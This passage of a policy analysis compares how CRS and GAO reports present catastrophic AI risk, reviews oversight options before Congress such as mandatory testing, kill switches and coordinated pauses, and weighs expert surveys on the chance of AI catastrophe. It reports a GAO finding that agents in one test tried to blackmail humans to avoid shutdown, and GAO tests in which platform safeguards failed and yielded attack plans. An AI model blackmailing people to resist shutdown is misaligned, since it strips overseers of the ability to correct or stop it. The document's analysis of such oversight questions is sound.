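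GAO's September 2025 Spotlight on agents is much more direct about loss of control. GAO writes that agents could misinterpret a user's goal or take unethical actions to achieve it, and that in one test they "tried to blackmail humans to avoid being shut down". GAO reports the test result in its own voice, without attributing it to "some researchers" or qualifying it with "may". GAO doesn't say who ran the test, which models it involved or how often they attempted blackmail. The Spotlight's only listed reference is an October 2024 report by Helen Toner and colleagues at a Georgetown University research center, and GAO doesn't connect that report to the test.

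GAO presents the blackmail as an example of "unintended consequences and oversight", alongside unnoticed mistakes. An agent that resists shutdown is a more specific concern, because operators need to be able to switch off a faulty system. GAO does not discuss what might happen if a more capable agent succeeded. Still, an aide would learn more about loss of control from GAO's sentence on the blackmail than from the CRS briefing on agents and cyberattacks published five months later.

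Spotlights can go out of date quickly. In a September 2025 Spotlight, GAO described agents as limited to specific purposes and cited a study in which the best agent completed about 30 percent of software development tasks by itself. By November 2026, GAO was reporting that attackers had begun to use agents to carry out several stages of a cyberattack with little human help.

In its Spotlight on malicious use, GAO warns that no generative AI system is immune to misuse. It cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, along with others, has found that nobody can make an AI system fully secure. GAO also writes that developers' incentives favor better performance over security. It gives no source for this claim, which many developers would dispute. The claim is a stronger judgment about the industry than CRS makes in its briefing on Anthropic.

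The Spotlight lists advice on building weapons among the harmful content that AI can produce, but it does not estimate how likely anyone is to use such advice or how many people could die. GAO's chief scientist reviewed the document. A notice at the end calls it "not an audit product" and states that GAO may revise it as the science advances. Readers may overlook the notice because the Spotlight has a GAO report number like any other GAO product.

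### The cybersecurity assessment

GAO had better evidence for its November 2026 assessment. Its staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. They also had recent attacks to describe. GAO states that AI has enabled attackers to extend the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. In February, CRS had said only that some groups "could potentially perform" large-scale attacks with the help of AI agents.

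In one of GAO's two main examples, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords. The devices the attacker reportedly compromised had weak passwords and no second login step. In the other, from June, attackers used a group of AI agents to check whether malicious software could evade security products.

The February case matters because it is an example of uplift outside biology. It suggests that AI can help someone with little skill attack many targets, at least when those targets are badly protected. But GAO's evidence for both examples is industry reporting by companies that investigated or studied the attacks. Ordinary security failures also contributed in February, so the case doesn't show that the same attacker could have got into a well-defended power station.

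GAO reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well a generative AI model can attack or defend computer systems. Secrecy is part of the problem, but Congress would find it hard to compare models even if every developer published its test results. In its plain-language summary, GAO adds that defenders' AI tools are difficult to test and that there is too little data and guidance on how to use them.

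The experts at the meeting spoke mostly about problems defenders face when they use AI, such as cost, privacy and a shortage of skilled staff. GAO writes that "multiple experts" pointed to fragmented regulation and poor data sharing, which shows that more than one expert raised these problems but not how many did. Severe harm comes up mainly where GAO explains why it did the study, noting that attackers threaten essential services such as water and energy. The summary doesn't explicitly discuss loss of control, though GAO's policy options include limits on what AI can do without human approval.

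### Audits of federal AI use

GAO's findings are more reliable when it audits federal agencies, because laws, executive orders and official guidance set out what the agencies should produce, and GAO's staff can read the documents and count what is missing. But most of these audits cover how the government uses AI or manages its risks, and contain little about what the leading developers are building.

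In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO compared the lists of AI uses that 11 agencies had compiled for the White House budget office. The agencies reported 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Among these, uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. GAO confirmed with the agencies which uses involved generative AI, checked the data for problems such as duplicates and missing entries, and judged the lists reliable enough for a general overview.

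The growth is real, but the counts are a poor measure of danger. Of the 282 generative AI uses in 2024, about 61 percent were for internal support, such as improving written communications and finding information. Agencies had only proposed 84 of the 282 and were still buying or developing another 75. A tool that summarizes memos and one that helps analyze medical scans each count as one use. GAO left out the Defense Department because it is exempt from parts of the reporting requirement.

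Agencies have also been careless with their lists of AI uses. GAO's first big audit of the lists, *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), covered 23 civilian agencies, 20 of which reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use, and two had listed things they later decided weren't AI. The Small Business Administration published no list for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The agency published its first list in March 2026, with seven uses, all at an early stage.

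### Risks to critical infrastructure

GAO's audit of infrastructure risk comes closer to addressing catastrophic harm. Critical infrastructure includes the systems that supply water, power and food. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the agencies responsible for this infrastructure 90 days to assess how AI could endanger it. They had to consider attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems and failures in those systems. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

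*DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) compares all 17 assessments with six steps drawn from federal guidance. GAO also asked experts, including some at DHS, whether these were the right steps. All 17 assessments identified uses of AI, and 16 fully identified ways to reduce risk. But only one estimated how likely any of the risks was, and none combined likelihood with the size of the harm to measure the level of risk. As a result, no agency could fully match its safeguards to its risks.

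This is one of the most useful findings in GAO's work on AI, because catastrophic risk depends on those two quantities. It means that in early 2024 the agencies responsible for protecting infrastructure hadn't worked out how much danger AI posed to it, not that the danger was great. They had some excuse, since they had only 90 days and the guidance from DHS didn't cover all six steps. GAO withheld the names of the agencies and sectors because the assessments could contain sensitive information, so readers can't tell whether the assessment for electricity was better than the one for farming.

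GAO's October 2024 report and its two Spotlights don't estimate likelihood either. GAO wrote them to explain the technology and had no duty to produce a full risk assessment. But Congress can't learn the chance of a severe AI accident from them or from the assessments that GAO criticized.

GAO made one recommendation, that DHS quickly update its guidance to fill the gaps, and DHS agreed. The work stalled in 2025, when the Trump administration began a review of preparedness and infrastructure policy and DHS paused the memorandum it had been working under. As of February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and DHS expected to finish the update by March 31, 2027, more than two years after GAO called for it.

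### What happened to GAO's recommendations

In its December 2023 audit, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Many were for agencies to correct their lists of AI uses. Others were to prepare plans that earlier orders and laws had required, or to take government-wide steps such as issuing guidance on buying AI and creating a job category for AI workers.

GAO reported in *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) that agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations by July 2025, and that 16 of the 19 agencies had carried out none. In April 2026 GAO still listed 31 as open. Its notes on individual recommendations date from 2024, so some agencies may have done work that GAO hadn't yet recorded.

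The count of four implemented recommendations may be too high. One of them asked the White House budget office to publish a schedule for its AI guidance. GAO closed it because Executive Order 14110 contained the necessary actions and deadlines, and still counts it as implemented even though President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The table gives the latest status of recommendations from four audits.

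| Audit | What GAO asked for | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI requirements, December 2023 | 35 actions by 19 agencies | 31 open, 4 implemented (April 2026) |
| AI risks to infrastructure, December 2024 | Better guidance from DHS | Open; DHS expects to finish by March 2027 |
| AI purchasing, January 2026 | Four agencies to collect lessons from AI contracts | All four agreed; GAO listed the Defense Department's as open |
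| Responsible AI in the Defense Department, October 2026 | Clearer roles and enough staff; Congress to consider ordering action on older advice | New in October 2026 |

Most of the 31 open recommendations concern records and plans. If every agency complied, the government would know more about its own AI, which would be useful. GAO does not recommend in any of the 35 that anyone test a frontier model or prepare for a loss of control, so an aide who cites "31 open AI recommendations" as evidence of catastrophic risk would be misusing the number.

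The count shows how slowly agencies respond to GAO, which cannot force them to act and also needs their cooperation. For the 2025 report, in which GAO identified 94 government-wide AI requirements, officials at the White House budget and science offices declined to meet GAO staff, though the science office sent written comments.

### Audits in 2026 and a gap

In October 2026, GAO published *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, an audit of the Defense Department's Responsible AI program, which is supposed to make the department's AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and those GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO found problems with the program's collaboration and staffing. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*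 that the office in charge of the program had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026.

The department can't easily dismiss these findings as speculation, since GAO counted the posts. GAO also appealed to the department's desire to move fast, arguing that the military should develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently". A reader who cares mainly about speed could accept that argument without thinking AI especially dangerous. The audit is evidence about whether the department has the people to manage AI risks, but GAO didn't set out to determine how large those risks are.

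An audit of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could give GAO a much closer look at frontier AI models. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all agreed, voluntarily, to let it examine models before release.

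GAO does not appear to have published an audit of CAISI. Through such an audit, GAO could tell Congress whether CAISI has enough staff and time, and whether companies give it the access they promised and fix the problems it finds. GAO would be checking whether the people responsible for judging a risk had done so properly, as it did with the infrastructure assessments, so it wouldn't have to decide how likely a catastrophe is.

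### GAO's own testing

GAO reported in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) that four widely used AI platforms had produced workable attack plans. Dille (2026) covered the finding for the news site Nextgov in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*.

GAO's statement is a different kind of evidence from the attributed claims common in CRS briefings. If an analyst writes that some researchers argue that people can defeat AI safeguards, the sentence is true as long as a few researchers argue this, even if the safeguards work perfectly. The analyst can defend it with a citation. But if GAO writes that safeguards failed in its test, that is true only if they did, and GAO has to defend it with evidence of what happened.

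An attributed claim is evidence that someone holds an opinion, but it doesn't show how many experts share it. A cautious analyst may use the same words for a view held by nine in ten specialists as for one held by one in ten. A finding is evidence about the AI system itself. It can be wrong if the test was poor, but its truth doesn't depend on how many people agree with it.

A skeptical congressional aide can discount a warning from OpenAI or Anthropic as self-interested, but GAO sells no AI models and has no obvious reason to exaggerate what they can do. In October 2024, GAO could only repeat what developers had told it about their safeguards. By testing a system itself, GAO can check such assurances against what the system does.

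But GAO also uses its own voice for statements that its staff haven't checked in this way, so a reader deciding how much weight to give a statement has to look at how GAO came to know it. GAO staff counted the AI uses on agencies' lists and read the 17 infrastructure assessments themselves, but they relied on industry reports for the cyberattacks of 2026. In the July 2025 audit, GAO says flatly, without citing a source, that generative AI systems "are not cognitive", which is closer to a philosophical position than an audit finding.

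A failed safeguard doesn't settle how worried Congress should be about catastrophe, because the chance of a real attack also depends on who wants to carry one out, whether they could do it without AI, and what would stop them. Experts who agree on a test result can still disagree about all of these. The result has little bearing on loss of control. GAO doesn't appear to have published a test of that, and its clearest statement on the subject is the sentence about blackmail, which comes from an experiment it does not identify.

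## The oversight options CRS and GAO put before Congress

Laurie Harris's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2025, contains the longest CRS list of options on AI. A July 2026 briefing on Executive Order 14409 adds the choice between voluntary and mandatory testing of frontier models. GAO offers its own options in its technology assessments. Some members of Congress have since proposed much stronger measures, such as letting the government suspend development of a dangerous model.

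### Options in the 2025 report

The Congressional Research Service report offers five broad options, which Congress could combine. The table gives the arguments Harris makes or reports about each one.

| Course | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present arrangements | No new law specific to AI | Adds no constraints on AI companies | Companies face a patchwork of state laws, which is hardest on small firms |
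| Use agencies' existing powers | A plan that sets out each agency's duties on AI safety | Could make federal AI policy clearer and more consistent | None given |
| Create new rules across sectors | Impact assessments, outside audits, labels on AI content | Holds companies accountable; some business groups want rules too | Firms that ask for rules may be protecting themselves |
| Support AI development | Test facilities, exemptions for supervised trials, computing for researchers | Could increase innovation and competition | None given |
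| Join international efforts | Shared policy goals with like-minded countries | Could help trade and oversight | Rules can affect a country's competitiveness |

Both of Harris's arguments about keeping current arrangements concern the burden on companies. New federal rules would constrain them, but without federal rules they have to comply with different laws in different states. She doesn't mention that AI could cause serious harm while Congress waits. Much earlier in the report, she quotes the Stanford warning against waiting for complete information, but an aide who turns straight to the options won't see it.

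Relying on agencies' existing powers makes sense only if those powers are sufficient, and it isn't clear that they are. The White House budget office directed agencies to report on their legal authority over AI, but Harris writes that few appear to have published full answers. She suggests that Congress could ask the agencies directly or have GAO assess their authority. This is one of her more useful options, because it would test the claim that current law is enough.

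Her example of an agency using its existing powers is the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid. The commission alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition unfairly, and the company agreed not to use it for five years. But the commission acted after the alleged harm, and enforcement of that kind would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Before presenting options, Harris discusses rules that depend on how much computing power a company uses to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By May 2025, only xAI's Grok-3 had passed that threshold, according to an analysis Harris cites. She writes that rules for a specific technology might be better targeted but too rigid to keep up with new risks. Any fixed threshold has this problem, though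 Congress could let an agency adjust the threshold.

Licensing appears among the options only as a proposal made by others. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Harris presents this as an example of an industry proposal that may serve the industry's own interests, and reports concerns that licensing would make it harder for startups and open-source developers to compete. Both objections are reasonable, but she gives no argument for licensing, such as that a regulator could stop a dangerous model before its release.

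### Voluntary and mandatory testing

As the Congressional Research Service explains in its briefing of July 9, 2026, Executive Order 14409 directs the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop the classified cyber tests that determine which frontier models are covered. The order also asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

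The review is voluntary, and the order doesn't require companies to get a license or approval before release. CRS writes that early access could help agencies find vulnerabilities in a model and ways it could be misused. Companies that take part may get closer cooperation on security, but may also face more probing questions about how they built and tested their models.

CRS then warns that major developers could refuse to take part, that the criteria could leave out models that matter, and that the review could be too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. These are CRS's own criticisms, and they are much more specific than anything Harris writes about keeping present arrangements.

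The first gap may be small for now, because five leading developers have agreed to reviews by the Commerce Department's CAISI. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and it has the most reason to do so when a review threatens to delay an important product. The second gap could be larger than CRS suggests. Because the order selects models for review based on their cyber capabilities, a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at biology might escape review.

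CRS also points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model or provide new money. For example, the Treasury Department hadn't specifically requested 2027 funds for a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities. The administration launched the clearinghouse anyway, as GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse's terms were still unsettled in August, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly report on Washington.

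Congress could instead require testing. CRS gives this option half a sentence, asking whether concerns about safety and security "warrant the establishment of federal requirements". It doesn't say who would run the tests, what would happen to a model that failed, or what the tests would cost. Readers can infer one argument for a requirement from the gaps in the voluntary review: companies could no longer refuse. But a mandatory review could still cover too few models or end too soon.

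CRS cites two legislative proposals on testing. One is a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would cover security testing of frontier models. The other is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356. It is an odd example for a briefing on advanced AI and cybersecurity, since the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes it as protecting people from bias and discrimination by algorithms. CRS does not mention a closer match, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. That bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program before release.

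### Agreements to slow down

AI companies could also agree among themselves to slow development, if the law allowed it. Jay Sykes, a CRS attorney, opens his legal note *Artificial Intelligence Safety Collaboration and Antitrust Law* with a proposal of this kind, according to Targeted News Service. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the industry should develop frontier models more slowly to reduce risk. OpenAI also wanted Congress to clarify whether rivals could legally coordinate a slowdown, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*.

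Antitrust law poses a problem for a coordinated pause because it restricts agreements between competitors. According to a June 2026 article in Lawfare, if a court saw the pause as a restriction on output, it would treat the pause as illegal per se, and the companies couldn't defend it by showing that it made people safer. The article discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until the problem is fixed. The legal risk depends partly on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

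Congress already had a bill on this when Sykes wrote. The Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, sponsored by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training or release of models. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any such delay. A company that was sued would have to prove it had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. The risks include AI that helps with biological weapons and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down. The bill describes loss of control more clearly than CRS does in its 2026 briefings.

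An August 2026 article in Just Security supports the bill, arguing that pressure to release more capable models leaves companies less time to build safeguards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is reasonable because a pause among the leading companies could protect their position. The bill's notice and proof requirements address part of this worry, but a court might still struggle to tell a safety motive from a commercial one.

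CRS covers competition in a separate briefing, *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI* (2026). CRS updated it on November 17, seven weeks after the notice of Sykes's paper, but it doesn't mention safety agreements or that leading AI companies want Congress to loosen antitrust laws so they can slow down. The briefing discusses amending those laws only as a way to increase enforcement.

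### GAO's policy options

Many of GAO's policy options don't require a law, because GAO writes them for agencies and companies as well as Congress. Its April 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects included options to collect better data, encourage the use of existing risk frameworks, and share best practices. These could help fill the information gaps GAO identified, but encouragement may do little when a company has a commercial reason to keep the information secret.

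The November 2026 cybersecurity assessment includes an option to limit what AI can do without human approval. Of the two agencies' options, this one comes closest to a rule for keeping AI under control. Its effect would depend on who adopted it, because a law would bind every company it covered, whereas a company could drop its own policy at any time.

GAO also offers the status quo as an option, and sometimes describes its risks. In its 2020 assessment of AI tools for patient care, GAO wrote that current efforts might resolve the challenges without new policies, but warned that they might also remain unresolved or get worse, for example if hospitals' use of AI became more unequal. GAO didn't quantify this risk or tell Congress to act.

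### How the options compare with bills

The table compares the agencies' options with measures in bills from 2025 and 2026. Except for the Risk Evaluation Act, the bill descriptions follow Steptoe, which tracks selected AI legislation. "2025 report" means *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

| Measure | In the CRS or GAO options? | Proposal in Congress | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for AI developers | Only as Altman's proposal, in the 2025 report | None in Steptoe's list; H.R. 9442 calls for federal approval of AI products | The 2025 report |
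| Mandatory testing before release | Yes, in the July 2026 briefing | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The bill, by nine months |
| Mandatory outside evaluation | Audits only, mostly as other people's proposals, in the 2025 report | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Both CRS documents |
| Incident reporting | Only as a European Union rule, in the 2025 report | AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477; FRONTIER Act | The 2025 report |
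| Ability to shut down AI | No; GAO's option on human approval is the closest | AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | The bill preceded GAO's option |
| Government power to suspend development | No | FRONTIER Act | Both CRS documents |
| Agreed limits on training | The subject of Sykes's note, which opens with Amodei's proposal | Schiff and Banks's bill, S. 5105 | The bill, by two months |
| A halt to building AI data centers | No; the 2025 report excludes infrastructure | Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, H.R. 9442 | The 2025 report |

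The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combines several of these measures. The largest developers would have to hire government-licensed outside evaluators to assess how well they control catastrophic risk. The evaluators would report at least every six months and refer any model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for 90 days. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents. The bill would block some new state rules on frontier AI, which would partly address Harris's concern about a patchwork.

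The narrower bills would respond to problems more directly. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of certain models seven days to notify the Commerce Department of a reportable event. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut a system down. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam also wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover containment after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

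Timing explains many of the gaps in CRS's options. Members introduced H.R. 9914, the House version of Schiff and Banks's bill, on July 23, 2026, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). That was two weeks after CRS published its briefing on the executive order. The House numbers its bills in order, and the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act have higher numbers, so they can't be older than H.R. 9914. The AI Incident Reporting Act has a lower number and may predate the briefing, but it is certainly newer than Harris's report.

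Timing is a weaker explanation for what CRS has published since. No title on the CRS list of November 20 mentions the FRONTIER Act, although one mentions an act on intimate images. CRS may discuss the bill in another product or in confidential memoranda, but its main public report on AI regulation includes a 2023 suggestion from Altman and does not mention this bipartisan bill to suspend dangerous models.

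### What waiting could cost

CRS usually lists inaction or keeping current policy early among its options. The first option in the competition briefing is that Congress "might choose not to pursue legislative action", since it could decide there is already enough competition. In the 2025 report, Harris discusses keeping present arrangements before new rules. In the briefing on the executive order, CRS asks whether Congress should maintain the voluntary approach or whether safety concerns warrant requirements.

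The words "maintain" and "warrant" imply that Congress needs a good reason to require testing but not to leave it voluntary. It's natural to start with the option that changes least, and Congress does need votes to pass a law but not to leave things as they are. Still, CRS could ask a more even question, such as whether voluntary or mandatory testing would better balance safety and cost.

None of these three documents estimates the harm that waiting could cause or the cost of regulation, so CRS treats the two options alike in this respect. CRS has good reason to be careful. Estimating the harm from waiting would require judging how likely a catastrophe is, how much damage it would do, and how far a law would reduce the risk, and experts disagree about all three. A large estimate beside the option to wait would also read like a recommendation to act, and CRS doesn't make recommendations.

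This defense is a persuasive reason to leave out a single precise figure, but a much less persuasive reason not to describe the consequences of waiting in words. CRS already describes them when they fall on companies, as in Harris's warning about the patchwork of state laws. It also lists the weaknesses of the voluntary review without recommending a mandatory one. So Harris could have written that if Congress waits, a developer might release a model that helps people build weapons before any agency has the authority to stop it.

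GAO's practice also weakens the defense, because GAO sometimes recommends actions without estimating the downside of waiting, and at other times describes that downside without recommending anything. It could tell DHS to improve its guidance on infrastructure just by showing that the guidance was incomplete. In the assessment of patient care, GAO described a downside of the status quo and left the choice to policymakers. The Congressional Budget Office routinely estimates what bills would cost the government without saying how members should vote.

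The comparison with GAO is limited because Congress has passed no broad law on frontier models. GAO can measure agencies against existing laws and guidance, but it has little to measure developers against. To recommend such a law, GAO would have to judge the danger itself, which it hasn't done.

An analyst who can't estimate how much harm waiting would do can still tell Congress what it would learn in the meantime. If companies had to report serious incidents, Congress would spend a year's delay gathering evidence about how often safeguards fail, but without those reports it could wait a year and learn little. CRS doesn't distinguish between waiting with and without such reports when it offers Congress the option of leaving things as they are.

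## How the reports compare with surveys and reviews of expert opinion

Several research groups have asked experts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the experts disagree. The surveys are flawed, and their most alarming results depend heavily on how "catastrophe" is defined. They can still be used to check whether a phrase like "some researchers argue" fairly represents expert opinion to Congress.

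### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

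On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new measures. The highest figures were 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and 21 percent for people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts thought cost-effective safeguards would cut both figures to about 12 percent, and the figure for misaligned AI from about 17 percent to 9 percent.

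Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, or if democracy collapsed worldwide. A cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses but killed nobody would qualify. Two experts could therefore both answer 20 percent while one had a pandemic in mind and the other a banking crisis. Readers also can't add the estimates together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap, and the researchers didn't ask about that chance directly.

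The panel wasn't a random sample either. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts by email or on a colleague's suggestion, and 163 of them (20 percent) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Some risks had as few as 34 raters. All of them claimed expertise in the risk they rated, and specialists in a danger may worry about it more than others do. The published figures are averages, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic outcomes.

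The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel of experts in May and June 2026, uses a much higher threshold for catastrophe. It counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 2 percent if progress was slow, with AI still only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10 percent if progress was rapid, with AI able by then to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

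For 2030, the same experts gave 0.08 percent and 1 percent, far below the 21 percent in the Delphi study for almost the same period. Much of the gap must come from the definitions, since the institute's threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. When the institute lowered the threshold to 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert's answer rose to 62 percent. A statement that experts see "a chance of catastrophe" from AI could refer to any of these figures.

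The institute's panel, LEAP, includes experts from more fields than a survey of AI researchers would. An earlier round, *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 staff members of policy think tanks. But LEAP's 2026 summary gives median answers without showing how widely the experts differed.

Combining the slow and rapid forecasts into one number requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. In 2025 the institute published a figure of 23 percent that seemed to be this probability. Critics pointed out that the experts had instead predicted how many panelists would later say that the rapid scenario had come true, which is not the probability of the scenario. The institute corrected its wording, according to a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Since forecasting specialists made this mistake, a congressional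 analyst summarizing their work in one sentence could make it too.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from an older survey, which the research group AI Impacts emailed in October 2023 to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Grace, Stewart and colleagues released the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version in October 2025. The 2,778 respondents were 15 percent of the people the survey reached. The researchers offered each respondent $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people who worried about risk wouldn't be especially likely to take part.

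Respondents first had to imagine AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and say how good or bad its long-run effects would be. Each also received, at random, one of three questions about extinction.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
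| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent, severe loss of power for humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that people's inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The 10 percent median is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the group that considered only loss of control gave higher answers, although the medians exaggerate the difference. In that group, 51 percent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent in the other group. That small gap was enough to raise the median from 5 to 10 percent, probably because people like round numbers.

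About 68 percent of respondents thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one. Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Of those who answered another question, 55 percent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

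The figures are also three years old and may have been changing even then. In the 2022 survey, 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 38 percent in 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and survey leader Katja Grace wrote in its October 2025 *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon".

### Experts who expect less harm

Several groups of experts have given much lower numbers or more hopeful answers. Grace and colleagues review a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. Among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, the median was 0.38 percent. According to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, individual forecasts in the tournament ran from less than one in a million to 37 percent, even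 without the most extreme answers. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72 percent were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 percent were pessimistic.

Some experts expect AI to change society a great deal but not to overwhelm it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. In the institute's 2026 survey, some forecasters argued that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity. This is a sensible reason for lower estimates, but it assumes that the smaller disasters happen early enough and that governments respond to them. Optimists and pessimists in the survey agreed that faster progress would leave governments less time to respond.

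In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field attributed part of the disagreement to differences in knowledge, as many of the AI experts he surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the two camps he found, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control.

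In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a higher median chance of extinction or a similar outcome (9 percent) than those who had thought little about it (5 percent). Reading more about safety could make experts worry more, but Grace and colleagues warn that people who are already worried may be the ones who choose to think about the question. The surveys can't separate these explanations, so they don't show which group is better informed about the danger.

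### The International AI Safety Report

Analysts who distrust polls can instead use a review of the evidence, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). The report covers the risks of general-purpose AI one by one, from biased algorithms to loss of control, and describes where experts agree and disagree. An advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations supported the work.

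The review format suits CRS and GAO well. Experts may agree that AI can help hackers but disagree about whether people could lose control of it. A review can explain both positions and the evidence for each, which a survey with one question about extinction can't do. An analyst who cites a review also doesn't have to choose which experts to quote.

The review doesn't measure how many experts hold each view, so readers in Congress can't tell whether "experts disagree" means an even split or a few dissenters. The nominating bodies it lists include Britain, China and the European Union, but not the United States. A skeptical member might therefore see it as a foreign document, although that has no bearing on whether its science is right.

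### One survey written three ways

The first question in the 2023 survey shows how much depends on wording. About 42 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 percent chance, 20 percent gave it at least 5 but less than 10, and 38 percent gave it 10 or more. An analyst could summarize these answers in any of three ways:

1. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.
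2. The median researcher surveyed gave such an outcome a 5 percent chance.
3. Of the researchers surveyed, 38 percent gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

All three are accurate. The table compares the real answers with four invented ones to show what each summary rules out.

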